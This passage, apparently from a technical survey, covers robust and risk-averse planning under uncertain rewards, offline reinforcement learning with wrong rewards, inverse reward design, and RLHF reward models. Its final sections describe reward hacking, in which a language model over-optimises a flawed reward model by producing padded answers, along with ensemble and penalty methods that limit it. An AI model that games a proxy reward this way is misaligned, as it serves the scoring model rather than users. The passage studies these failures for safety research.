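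Mixing the plans lowers the percentile, so A and B are separate local maxima. If B scored 12 wherever it now scores 10, a solver that started at A and made small improvements would still never reach B. The solver in effect has to choose which reward functions to do badly on, and with 100 sampled functions and ε = 10%, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten of them. When only the rewards are uncertain, every local maximum of CVaR is also a global maximum.

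Later work finds the same mixture of easy and hard cases. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2022) assumes that the agent knows the transitions but has only partial information about the reward distribution. Some versions of the problem reduce to second-order cone programmes, while others become mixed-integer, copositive or biconvex problems, none of which has a fast general method. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) cites Delage and Mannor for the result that optimising a percentile is NP-hard in general, and approximates the solution with robust planning.

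| Criterion | Only rewards uncertain | Only dynamics uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Ordinary planning with the mean reward | NP-hard |
| Worst case, rectangular set | Robust Bellman equation | Robust Bellman equation |
| Worst case, finite list | Linear programme | NP-hard, even with two models |
| CVaR, finite list | Linear programme | NP-hard, since it includes the worst case |
| Percentile | Cone programme if Gaussian, hard in general | Hard in general |

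The percentile is harder to optimise than CVaR, but it can be easier to estimate. Ruan and colleagues simulated a choice between two actions whose rewards had fat-tailed distributions, using 1,000 samples of each. An agent that compared estimated percentiles picked the better action more often than one that compared estimated CVaRs, because a CVaR estimate depends on a few extreme samples.

### Doubt as a penalty

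Both kinds of doubt can also be written as a penalty on the ordinary return, called a regulariser. Many reinforcement learning algorithms already regularise the policy by rewarding the agent for keeping some randomness in its choices, because this helps with exploration or stability. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) prove in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* that planning for the worst possible rewards, when each state has its own separate set of them, is the same problem as planning with such a regulariser.

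If the true rewards for the actions in a state lie within a distance α of the written ones, the penalty in that state is α times the square root of the sum of the squared action probabilities. That square root is 1 for a deterministic choice and 0.71 for an even split between two actions, so the agent can lower the penalty by randomising. Derman and colleagues conclude that the computation needed to solve these reward-robust problems grows no faster than for ordinary planning.

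Gadot and colleagues extend this to reward sets that link every state. Their set contains every reward table within a total distance α of the written table R₀. They prove that the worst-case return of a policy is

return under R₀ − α ‖d‖,

where ‖d‖ is the length of the occupancy measure if the distance is the ordinary straight-line one. Take a policy that makes 3 visits to one place and 4 to another, and let α = 2. The length of d is 5, so the penalty is 10. The adversary lowers the first reward by 1.2 and the second by 1.6, in proportion to the visits, and 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 is indeed 10. A set that allowed each reward to fall by 2 separately would cost the agent 14.

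The usual robust Bellman equation gives the wrong answer for a linked set because, as Gadot and colleagues show, it solves the problem for the smallest rectangular set that contains the linked one. The per-step worst case in inverse reward design, which penalised the robot for both the clover and the moss, is therefore the reward counterpart of rectangularity. When the uncertainty is about rewards, a planner can avoid the extra pessimism by optimising the occupancy measure directly.

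In a small test, Gadot and colleagues drew 1,000 reward tables from a correlated normal distribution unknown to the agent. The agent with the linked set had a better average over the worst 5% of draws than one with a rectangular set, and its results depended less on choosing the right α. They also trained agents on two simulated control tasks, a car on a hill and a four-legged walker, then moved a penalised region that had stayed fixed in training. When the region moved far enough, their agent outperformed both an ordinary agent and one trained on varied rewards. It did better even under the original reward, which they attributed to a known side benefit of regularisation.

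The uncertainty in these tests is not much like a designer's mistake, though, because a ball around the written reward treats every entry as equally suspect. Suppose the proxy gives the road a return of 6 and the short cut over the flower bed a return of 5, and let α = 4. An ordinary robot always takes the road. For the cautious robot, the road's worst case is 6 − 4 = 2, while splitting its trips evenly gives 5.5 − 4 × 0.71, or about 2.67. Pessimism about the reward therefore makes this robot drive over the flower bed on some of its trips. Gadot and colleagues note that their method also works with different weights for different entries, which would let the designers mark the flower bed as more doubtful than the road. But the designers would then need to know which entries are more doubtful, and translating the uncertainty into a penalty does not provide that information.

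Derman and colleagues show that uncertain dynamics need a further penalty term, which depends on the value function as well as the policy, so they call the resulting processes twice regularised. If a tenth of the probability could shift from a next state worth 9 to one worth −20, the worst-case loss is 2.9. If the two states are worth 9 and 8, the same shift loses only 0.1. By contrast, if an immediate reward could be 2 lower than estimated, the worst-case loss from that error is 2 whatever happens afterwards. Derman and colleagues therefore warn that regularising the policy alone covers uncertainty about rewards but not about dynamics. In *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, Derman, Men and colleagues (2023) turn the double penalty into learning algorithms, including one for problems too large to store values in a table.

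The extra term also makes learning harder. In the analysis by Gadot and colleagues, the number of rounds needed to bring a reward-robust policy within ε of the best grows like 1/ε. They quote a bound of 1/ε⁴ for uncertain transitions. Under these upper bounds, cutting the error to a tenth would take ten times as many rounds with uncertain rewards and 10,000 times as many with uncertain transitions, though actual runs may need fewer.

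A penalty can also represent doubt about the reward posterior. Ruan and colleagues consider every reward distribution within a distance θ of an estimated one, where distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The worst average return over these distributions is the estimated average minus θ times a length of d, which is the same kind of penalty as before. For percentiles, they find that doubting the distribution is equivalent to trusting it and choosing a smaller ε. An agent that wants a guarantee at ε = 5% but doubts its posterior can therefore plan with a smaller ε as though the posterior were right.

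### What the translations lose

Gadot and colleagues also prove that if the set of reward functions is closed, bounded and convex, the best worst-case return equals the lowest return that an optimal agent could have if it knew which function in the set was true. The cautious policy is therefore optimal for some single reward function in the set. At the sown bed, the cautious robot takes the same road as a robot that is certain the bed is worth −5, so an observer could not tell from their routes which robot was uncertain.

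Le Tallec shows that robust planning with a rectangular set is equivalent to risk-averse planning with known dynamics, provided a suitable risk measure is applied at every step. In the earlier slippery-ground example, a robot that knew the slip chance was 0.02 and judged the crossing by the average of its worst tenth of outcomes calculated a return of 3.2. A robot that averages over chance but allows for any slip chance up to 0.20 also gets 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × (−20) = 3.2, so for now the two make the same choice. After a thousand more crossings with a slip rate of 2%, the second robot can shrink its uncertainty set and cross. These crossings don't change the first robot's choice, because it already knew the slip chance.

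The most complete translation turns an unknown reward function into an unknown state. It adds to every state a label θ that names the true reward function, never changes and is hidden from the agent. "At the gate" becomes "at the gate, with a bed worth 0" or "at the gate, with a bed worth −15". There is now one known reward function,

r((s, θ), a) = r_θ(s, a),

and all the robot's doubt concerns which state it is in. The result is a partially observable Markov decision process, where an agent sees clues to its state and plans with a probability for each possibility. An unknown slip chance can go into the label in the same way, and Le Tallec relates the control of processes with constant unknown parameters to this model.

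The hidden label preserves the average return of every policy, including policies that learn, such as crossing the tile once to discover its penalty. But it obscures the linear structure that made the problem easy. Solving partially observable processes is PSPACE-hard in general, even though planning with the mean reward is enough when the robot will get no evidence about the reward. A worst-case planner must also keep θ fixed. If its equations allow a different θ at each step, the robot will again be penalized for both the clover and the moss.

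The modeller also has to specify how likely each clue is under each label, which again depends on what the label means. A wheel sensor can provide clues about whether the ground is wet or dry, but clues about the value of the bed have to come from what the designers write, say or do. If the modeller instead treats the recorded reward as a direct observation of the true one, the robot will cross the bed, record a 0 and permanently rule out −15, even though that may be the true value.

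## Whether caution about dynamics also protects against a wrong objective

A robot that is cautious about slipping can stay off the sown bed by luck. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that offline learning often provides this kind of accidental protection. They trained offline agents with rewards that were unrelated to the task or the exact opposite of the intended ones, and many still learned to do the task well.

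### Learning from the wrong rewards

Li and colleagues replaced the recorded rewards in standard logs with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards with their signs reversed. They ran five offline algorithms on each version: conservative Q-learning (CQL), implicit Q-learning, the Decision Transformer, which generates actions to fit a requested return, and two provably pessimistic algorithms called PSPI and ATAC. They trained about 16,000 agents, including tuning runs. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022) introduced ATAC in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. It trains a policy against a critic, which is trained to find value estimates that fit the log and make the policy look worse than the behaviour policy.

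The table gives ATAC's scores on some of the simulated movement tasks, where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. "Imitation" means copying the recorded actions without using rewards.

| Log | Recorded runs | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, middling policy | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, random policy | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
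| Walker, middling policy | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Hopper, many policies | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Half-cheetah, middling policy | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Half-cheetah, middling and expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Half-cheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On the first hopper log, agents trained on each of the three wrong rewards scored above 90, about twice the average of the recorded runs. The reversed reward penalises the one-legged robot for staying upright and for moving forward. The agent trained on it still kept the robot up for an average of 998 of a possible 1,000 steps, compared with 457 in the recorded runs.

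The wrong rewards even score higher than the true one on the first two logs, at least partly because Li and colleagues had removed the transitions in which the robot falls from only the logs with wrong rewards. When they also removed them from the logs with the true reward, its score rose from 84.8 to 88.1 on the first log and from 5.6 to 18.8 on the second, the random log. The removal accounts for at least half of the wrong rewards' advantage on the random log.

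They found similar results with a simulated robot arm. For each of 15 tasks, they recorded 10 runs of a competent scripted policy and 100 runs of the same policy with random noise added, then tested the agents on new goals. Imitation inserted a peg 58% of the time. ATAC did so 82% of the time with the true reward, 88% with zero reward and 92% with the reversed reward. But imitation was better at picking an object out of a bin. It succeeded 72% of the time, while ATAC succeeded only 41% of the time, even with the true reward.

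Shin, Dragan and Brown had reported a similar effect, also in 2023, using another offline algorithm and zero or random rewards. They conjectured that offline algorithms behave like imitation learning when the log comes from an expert. That would explain the last row of the table but not the first two, where the agents did much better than the policies that produced the logs.

### Staying inside the log

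Li and colleagues explain the effect with a small grid world in which an agent should reach a key and avoid lava. Recorded runs stopped early if they touched lava and otherwise continued until time ran out. An agent that reached the key could stay there forever. A pessimistic agent assigns a very low value to what follows the end of a recorded run, because the log contains no evidence about it. It therefore prefers runs that can continue, which lead to the key. The agent learned the same successful policy from all three wrong rewards, while plain imitation failed.

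They call this preference a survival instinct and describe it as a constrained problem:

choose the policy π that maximises the return under r̃, subject to C(π) = 0.

Here r̃ is the recorded reward, which may be wrong, and C(π) is the expected discounted number of steps that the policy takes outside the data support. The constraint covers all the agent's future steps. An agent that imitates the log picks recorded actions, but it may still reach a point where someone cut a recorded run short and have no data about what to do next.

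None of the algorithms includes this constraint explicitly. The proof derives it from a property called admissibility. An admissible algorithm finds a policy that does almost as well as any policy that stays within the data, and this holds for every reward function that agrees with r̃ on the data and takes any values between −R and 1 elsewhere. One of these reward functions subtracts a large fine, λ, for each step outside the data. Let π₀ be the best policy that never leaves the data, π̂ the learned policy, and e the small shortfall that admissibility allows. With V for the return under r̃, admissibility means that

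V(π₀) − [ V(π̂) − λ C(π̂) ] ≤ e,

and rearranging gives

C(π̂) ≤ [ e + V(π̂) − V(π₀) ] / λ.

If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the two returns can differ by at most 20. (The full proof uses a more careful bound.) With e = 1 and λ = 1,000, the learned policy therefore takes at most 0.021 discounted steps outside the data. Setting λ to 0 shows that the policy also comes within e of π₀ under the recorded reward. The argument holds only if R is at least λ + 1. A more pessimistic algorithm has a larger R, so λ can be larger. Li and colleagues prove admissibility for ATAC, PSPI, MOPO, MOReL and several other methods, but not for CQL.

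This argument doesn't use the true reward, so an agent that stays inside the data may still do the task badly. To ensure good performance, Li and colleagues add a condition on the log, which they call positive data bias. It requires every policy that nearly solves the constrained problem, under any of the wrong rewards being considered, to come within ε of the best possible return under the true reward. Under this condition, they prove as their main theorem that a sufficiently pessimistic agent with enough data will come within about ε of the best true return and will rarely leave the data support.

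A log from an optimal policy meets this condition with ε = 0, because the agent can stay inside the data only by acting optimally. A log of poor runs can also meet it if whoever recorded the runs stopped them when they went wrong, so that longer runs tend to be better. Li and colleagues call this a length bias. They conclude that offline learning is "doubly robust", since it can succeed with either a correct reward or a positively biased log.

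They estimate the bias of a log as J / (J − J_min), where J is the best possible return and J_min is the lowest return among agents trained on the three wrong rewards. With J set to an expert's score of 100, ATAC's results give about 12 for the first hopper log and 1.7 for the half-cheetah log that mixes middling and expert runs. Both J and J_min are returns under the true reward, so a designer who doesn't have that reward can't use this estimate to tell whether the log will compensate for a wrong one.

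### Where the protection fails

The hopper log known as "medium-replay" comes from many policies and contains many ways of staying upright. When trained on this log, PSPI kept the robot up for all 1,000 steps with both the true and the reversed reward, but it scored 101.4 with the true reward and 31.0 with the reversed one. The reversed reward favoured staying upright without making much progress, which kept the robot within the data, whereas falling would have taken it outside.

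The half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, shows the same problem more clearly because its runs always last 1,000 steps, which removes any length bias. In the middling log, agents trained on the wrong rewards score little better than the recorded runs. In the log that mixes middling and expert runs, the agent trained on the reversed reward scored 41.0, well below the log's average of 64.4 and almost the same as the middling policy's 40.7. Both kinds of run are in the data, so pessimism did not prevent the agent from choosing either, and the reversed reward led it to the worse one.

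More varied data usually helps an offline agent because the log is then more likely to contain a good policy. Li and colleagues point out that when the reward is wrong, variety can do harm because it gives the agent more bad behaviours to choose from.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) had the most trouble with the wrong rewards. On the walker log from a middling policy, it scored 81.4 with the true reward but only 2.0, 1.2 and 14.5 with the zero, random and reversed rewards. However, its score with the true reward also dropped to 2.1 when Li and colleagues removed the transitions in which the walker falls. They suggest that CQL's training becomes less stable when nothing in the log marks the end of a run. On the expert walker log, CQL scored about 108 with every reward, and on the middling hopper log it scored 89.0 with the reversed one. Its low scores on the middling walker log are therefore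 weak evidence that CQL lacks a survival instinct when the objective is wrong.

The successes should also be discounted somewhat, because Li and colleagues used the true reward to choose how pessimistic most of the agents should be. For each log and each version of the reward, they tried up to four settings and kept the one with the best true score. In ATAC, a parameter β controls how closely the critic must fit the recorded rewards and transitions, so a smaller β means more pessimism. On the middling walker log, they chose β = 10 for the true reward and β = 0.1, the lowest option, for the reversed one. The true reward thus helped determine how much influence the false one had, and a designer without the true reward couldn't choose settings this way.

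### How the objective gets into the log

The reversed reward misrepresents the task, but the logs contain other information about it. The simulator ends a hopper's run when the robot drops too low or tilts too far, a rule someone chose because a hopper should not fall. Li and colleagues then removed the falls from the logs with wrong rewards, since an agent could otherwise fall and still stay within the data. For the arm tasks, they added a marker that ends a run when it succeeds. Without it, every run would have lasted 500 steps, and the logs would generally have had no positive bias. In both cases, people who knew the objective decided which endings the agent should avoid.

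Designers can also do this on purpose. On a safety benchmark with 16 tasks, Li and colleagues deleted every recorded step that incurred a safety cost and trained ATAC on the rest. The agent stayed within the cost limit on nine tasks, one of them exactly at the limit. The best specialised method for each task stayed within it on seven. But ATAC's cost was more than five times the limit on two of the driving tasks, and each result comes from only three training runs. With filtering, designers don't have to write a penalty into the reward, but someone still has to label the unsafe steps.

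Li and colleagues warn that the bias in a log, such as racial or gender bias, may also run against what the user wants, and then even a correct reward will not produce the right behaviour. The theorem assumes that the log covers the best policy, but a log from biased or careless people may not. Relabelling such data with a fairer reward may not remove the bias, because a pessimistic agent will still avoid whatever the log leaves out.

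### Imitation from the reward side

An agent that is pessimistic about its reward function can end up in much the same place. Suppose that, like one version of BROIL, it judges each policy by its advantage in return over a demonstrator. The rewards are again linear, μ and μ_E are the feature counts of the policy and the demonstrator, and W is the set of weights that the agent considers possible. The agent chooses the policy that maximises

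min over w in W of w · (μ − μ_E).

Now suppose that W contains −w whenever it contains w. If the policy has an advantage under w, it has an equal disadvantage under −w, so the minimum equals

− max over w in W of | w · (μ − μ_E) |.

This is never above zero. The demonstrator's policy reaches zero, and another policy reaches it only if w · μ = w · μ_E for every w in W. If W includes weights in every direction, that requires μ = μ_E. The most cautious policy is therefore one that matches the demonstrator's feature counts.

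When W contains every weight vector of length 1 or less, the worst-case advantage is minus the distance between μ and μ_E. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) identifies this case with an earlier apprenticeship learning method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng. Apprenticeship learning methods look for a policy that does at least as well as an expert's under every reward function in a class.

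The result depends on the mirror-image reward functions. Suppose a demonstrator harvests 3 crates of tomatoes and 5 of peppers, and a robot could harvest 4 and 6. If W contains all weights of length 1 or less, the worst-case advantage of the larger harvest is −√2, because some of the reward functions penalise extra crates. The robot therefore harvests exactly 3 and 5. If the designers know that neither crop has a negative value, they can restrict W to weights that are zero or positive and add up to 1. The worst-case advantage is then 1, and the robot harvests the extra crates. Umar Syed and Robert Schapire's 2007 apprenticeship learning algorithm uses a restricted set like this, so its agent can do better than its demonstrator.

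Ho and Ermon instead let the reward for each state and action take any value. They prove that an agent that infers a reward function from this unrestricted class and then optimises it has exactly the same occupancy measure as the expert. Their practical method, GAIL, relaxes exact matching. It trains a neural network to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's, while the agent learns to make the two harder to tell apart. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) also describes GAIL as matching occupancy measures with an added bonus for randomness.

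Ho and Ermon point out a practical drawback of exact matching. A finite sample of an expert's behaviour leaves most of a large environment unvisited, so the agent would have to avoid all those places just because it had no data about them. This avoidance is close to the survival instinct, but it comes from pessimism about the reward instead of the dynamics.

Matching the demonstrated feature counts can also make an agent behave oddly. Brown and colleagues tested LPAL, an apprenticeship method that penalises the largest deviation from those counts, in their gridworld with red and white squares. LPAL avoided red squares, but aiming for an exact match made it move very randomly, and it didn't always leave the grid quickly. The demonstration makes many of the mirror-image reward functions unlikely in BROIL's reward posterior, which gives the agent more room to improve on the demonstrator.

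Cheng and colleagues prove that for every β ≥ 0, ATAC's ideal policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy under the recorded reward, provided that the critic can represent the relevant value functions. At β = 0, the algorithm comes close to matching the behaviour policy's occupancy measure if the critic is flexible enough. It uses no recorded rewards or transitions in this case, so the guarantee also holds for the reward function the designers intended, as long as the critic can represent its values. As β increases, the agent can improve more on the logged behaviour under the recorded reward, but it loses the guarantee under any other reward function.

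### What the data can and cannot protect

Human evidence usually settles some parts of the reward and leaves others open. Suppose the robot knows the value of everything except the flower bed, whose weight could be anywhere between −b and b. Its worst-case advantage over the drivers who demonstrated the task is then

known advantage − b × | difference in visits to the bed |,

while a robot that is pessimistic about dynamics in effect maximises

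recorded return − λ × visits outside the data.

If the drivers never crossed the bed, both penalties apply to the same steps. Before penalties, the short cut returns 9 and crosses the bed once, while the road returns 6. The first robot therefore keeps to the road if b is above 3, and the second if λ is above 3. Either kind of pessimism protects the bed if it is strong enough, but both depend on the drivers having had the good sense to keep off it.

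The protection disappears if the drivers crossed the bed on one trip in ten, unaware of the damage. Their average return under the intended reward is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−6) = 4.8. A robot that matches their feature counts also crosses on one trip in ten and earns the same average. The robot that is pessimistic about dynamics may do worse. The crossing is now inside the data support, so the survival constraint allows it on every trip, and the proxy reward is still 9 for crossing and 6 for not crossing. With a long enough log, the robot will cross every time and earn −6 under the intended reward. To prevent this, someone who knows about the damage has to remove the crossings from the log or correct the reward.

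## Whether the reward posterior is wide enough: theory and evidence from language models

A robot that is uncertain about its objective might avoid the bed that the careless drivers crossed, but only if it assigns some probability to a reward function in which beds matter. In the examples so far it usually did, because the score of −15 was among the possibilities it started with. Real designers have to choose those possibilities before they know what the robot will encounter.

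### A class that leaves out the right answer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own method, inverse reward design, which considers only linear reward functions. They expect that no linear reward function would represent the designer's intent well if the robot observed Lavaland's terrain as colour values.

Suppose a robot sees only the amounts of red, green and blue in the ground ahead. Tarmac is black (0, 0, 0), sand is yellow (1, 1, 0), tulips are red (1, 0, 0) and seedlings are green (0, 1, 0). The designers would score tarmac and sand at 0, and tulips and seedlings at −15. With a linear reward, tarmac scores 0 whatever the weights on the three colours. If the robot learns the correct scores for sand and tulips, the tulip score fixes the weight on red at −15, and the sand score then fixes the weight on green at +15.

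The robot is now certain that seedlings are worth +15. Every reward function it still considers assigns them that value, so the worst case is also +15, and a cautious robot will go out of its way to drive over them. Adding a fourth weight, on the product of red and green, would fix this. The robot would again be uncertain about the value of seedlings, and would avoid them if it planned for the worst case. But it would also be uncertain about more colours, and so would avoid more ground.

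### Misreading what people do

A robot also needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how people's preferences lead to their actions. A common choice is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study what happens when the assumption is wrong. In their set-up, a person with true reward R* behaves according to one model, g, while the learner assumes another, f. With unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward R_h that satisfies

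f(R_h) = g(R*).

Suppose drivers cross the sown bed on two trips out of three because they can't see the seeds. As before, the road returns 6 and the short cut returns 9 before any damage. A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality interprets the 2 to 1 odds as a difference in return of log 2, or about 0.69. It concludes that the short cut is worth 6.69 and that the drivers score the bed at −2.31, when the true score is −15. Observing more trips only narrows the reward posterior around −2.31, so with enough data the cautious robot also crosses the bed.

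Skalse and Abate call a behavioural model f robust to g, within an error ε, if a learner that assumes f always infers a reward within ε of the true one when people follow g. They prove that this holds exactly when people behave as f would predict for some reward function within ε of their own. The theorem covers models in which any two rewards that produce the same behaviour are equivalent. The drivers behave as f would predict for a bed reward of −2.31, which is far from −15. The learner can't detect the mistake from the data, because every crossing rate between 0 and 1 fits some reward for the bed.

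Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. Suppose the designers value one route at 0.01 more than another. Boltzmann rationality predicts that they take the better route 50.25% of the time, but a slight habit lowers this to 49.75%. The learner then ranks the routes in the wrong order, and its error is 1, the maximum on Skalse and Abate's scale. This overstates the practical harm, since the designers lose only 0.01. The loss is much larger for the robot on the seed bed, which earns −6 where the road would have earned 6.

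Treating the behavioural model as unknown too doesn't solve the problem by itself, as Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018. As Skalse and Abate summarise the result, a learner cannot recover both a reward function and a behavioural model from a single data set, even if it favours the pair that is simplest overall. For example, a driver who keeps to the road may like the road and drive sensibly, or may hate the road and always do the opposite of what he wants. The second description is hardly longer than the first, so a preference for simplicity does little to rule it out.

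A robot that kept both descriptions would have to consider every reward function together with its mirror image. If it were cautious, it would then go back to copying the demonstrator. To do better, it would need an assumption about people that its data can't test.

### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much designers would have to convey about their preferences to make an objective safe. In their model, the true reward r* scores outcomes, which can be whole future histories. The agent receives a fixed proxy r̂, learns how its environment works, and picks the policy that maximises the proxy.

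They define catastrophe relative to two reference values. The contemporary value V₀ is the best expected return of any policy chosen without information about the environment or the true reward. An example of such a policy is an untrained neural network controlling a humanoid robot, which will fall over and do little harm. The primordial value V̄ is the best expected return of a fully informed agent whose reward function carries no information about the designers' wishes. Such an agent may rearrange the world in pursuit of an arbitrary goal. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† that lies between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward that the fully informed agent obtains.

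The main theorem gives a lower bound on the information that a proxy must contain to stay above the threshold:

bits ≥ (1/p) × KL( V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2 ).

Each outcome has a probability with which a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over environments, and p is the largest of these averages. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V† and V̄ + σ̄/2. If these are 0.5 and 0.01, the divergence is about 2.3 bits, and if p is one in a million, a safe proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. The factor 1/p arises because a safe outcome is useless if the agent can't reach it, so the designers have to supply a long list of alternatives.

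But 2.3 million bits is only about 0.3 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues reach prohibitive amounts by estimating that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes, though these figures are only illustrative. The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about the next. A second theorem lets rewards be equal within groups of outcomes and independent between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that this need not reduce the number of bits needed by much, because similar outcomes tend to be possible in the same environments. Human preferences surely have more structure than that, so the results are better evidence for the mechanism than for any particular number of bits.

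Neither theorem directly covers a cautious planner. The theorems require a proxy that the designers fix without reference to the environment. A cautious planner can behave as if it were certain of a single reward function, but which one depends on the environment. The shortage of information in the designers' message still affects such a planner. If the message doesn't establish whether an outcome is bad, a planner with a wide prior remains uncertain and avoids the outcome, while a planner whose prior already excluded the bad case doesn't avoid it.

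Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. It applies to an agent that loses reward as its policy moves away from the best uninformed policies. If some of the uninformed policies are in fact better than others, then for any amount of information, however small, some proxy with no more than that amount beats V₀ when the penalty is strong enough. The theorem shows that a suitable penalty exists, but designers still have to find it.

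Not every loss is a catastrophe, and the same researchers offer a scale for telling them apart. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, define the baseline value as the expected return if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is the expected return of a history that has nothing to do with what the designers want. (Formally, they draw the history from the distribution with the shortest computer program, independently of the true reward.) Performance V is η-catastrophic if

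V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value.

In their example, a 48 × 48 grid has one best square and one worst square, both in unknown places. People have already moved the state close to the best square and keep moving it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the starting position and 3.7 from further human effort. The orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieved a value of 3.9 would have undone half of what people had accomplished or would go on to accomplish.

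The paper mainly offers definitions, but these help to judge what a cautious agent should guard against. If a designer with a phobia of spiders wants a city in the computer game Minecraft, the worst outcome would be a city of giant spiders. An agent with unrelated aims would be far more likely to leave random blocks. A planner that includes the negation of every reward function guards against the city of spiders, but in doing so it gives up most improvements on what people already do.

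### What a reward model learns

Language models let researchers study doubt about rewards with hardly any doubt about dynamics. A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token to it, so the next state is certain. Many methods simplify further by treating a whole response as a single action and each prompt as a separate problem (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

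In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. Developers then fit a reward model, a neural network that gives each response a score r, so that

P(first preferred to second) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

A difference of 2 means people should prefer the first response about 88% of the time. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change these predicted preferences, so these rewards have no natural zero point either.

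In an example from Liu and colleagues, someone asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". The preferred answer names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source because political positions can change. A reward for accuracy would explain this preference, but so would a reward for length or for caveats. If the better answers in the data are usually longer, thousands more comparisons will do little to distinguish between these rewards.

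In the last stage, developers train the language model to maximise

average of r − β × KL( policy ‖ reference model ),

where the reference model is usually the language model before this stage and β sets the price of moving away from it. At the optimum, the probability of each response is proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(r/β).

Suppose the reference model gives a padded, useless response once in 1,000 tries, and the reward model wrongly scores it 5 points above everything else. The trained model gives that response 13% of the time at β = 1 and 96% of the time at β = 0.5. This is over-optimisation, a form of reward hacking. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it using a stronger "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. As training went on, the gap grew between the gold score and the score from the proxy reward model used in training.

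### Ensembles that share an error

A single reward score doesn't indicate how uncertain it is, so researchers often train several reward models and measure how much they disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) reviews three rules that Coste and colleagues introduced for combining the scores: take the average, take the lowest score, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. Coste and colleagues found that the cautious rules reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions but noted that the models in an ensemble can share failure modes.

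A shared error can make caution worse than useless. Suppose five reward models all learned to overrate length.

| | Scores from five reward models | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good short answer | 3.5, 1.0, 3.0, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Padded answer | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Averaging the scores selects the good answer, but taking the lowest score selects the padded one, because the models share a mistake that gives the padded answer consistently high scores, while their scores for the good answer vary. According to Hahami and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the lowest score can do worse than averaging when the ensemble is small or its members are correlated.

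*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) has the same weakness, stated as an explicit assumption. The method reduces the reward wherever several value estimates disagree or human annotators disagree, and it assumes that the average error in the reward is bounded by an increasing function of those two disagreements. But if three drivers who can't see the seeds all score the bed at 0, the error is 15 even though there may be no disagreement of either kind. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents than the baselines, in gridworlds and simulated robots with artificial annotators.

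*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) models the reward as a sum of non-negative factors, with one probability distribution over how strongly each response shows each factor and another over how much each factor counts. The model favours explanations that use few factors, which is meant to discourage it from relying on incidental features such as length. The paper reports less over-optimisation than strong baselines, without the computation needed to train several large reward models. A method like this can improve the set of candidate reward functions before a planner takes the worst case over it.

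### One formula from the average to the worst case

Hahami and colleagues show that the three rules for ensembles are versions of one calculation. Let p be a distribution over the score that a response deserves. An adversary may replace p with any other distribution Q, but pays β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The effective reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

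effective reward = min over Q of { average of r under Q + β × KL( Q ‖ p ) } = −β log E[ exp(−r/β) ].

The average E is taken under p, and the adversary's best choice multiplies the probability of each score by exp(−r/β) before rescaling.

Suppose a response's true reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability. At β = 1, the adversary raises the probability of −1 from 0.5 to 0.88, which lowers the average reward from 0 to −0.76. Adding the penalty of 0.33 for changing the probabilities gives an effective reward of −0.43.

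| β | Effective reward | Average minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 1 | −0.43 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | −0.93 | −5 |

A large β penalizes the adversary's changes so heavily that the result approaches the plain average of 0. As β shrinks, the result approaches the worst case of −1. The last column shows the variance rule, which equals the effective reward exactly when p is a normal distribution. At β = 0.1 it gives −5, although no score below −1 is possible.

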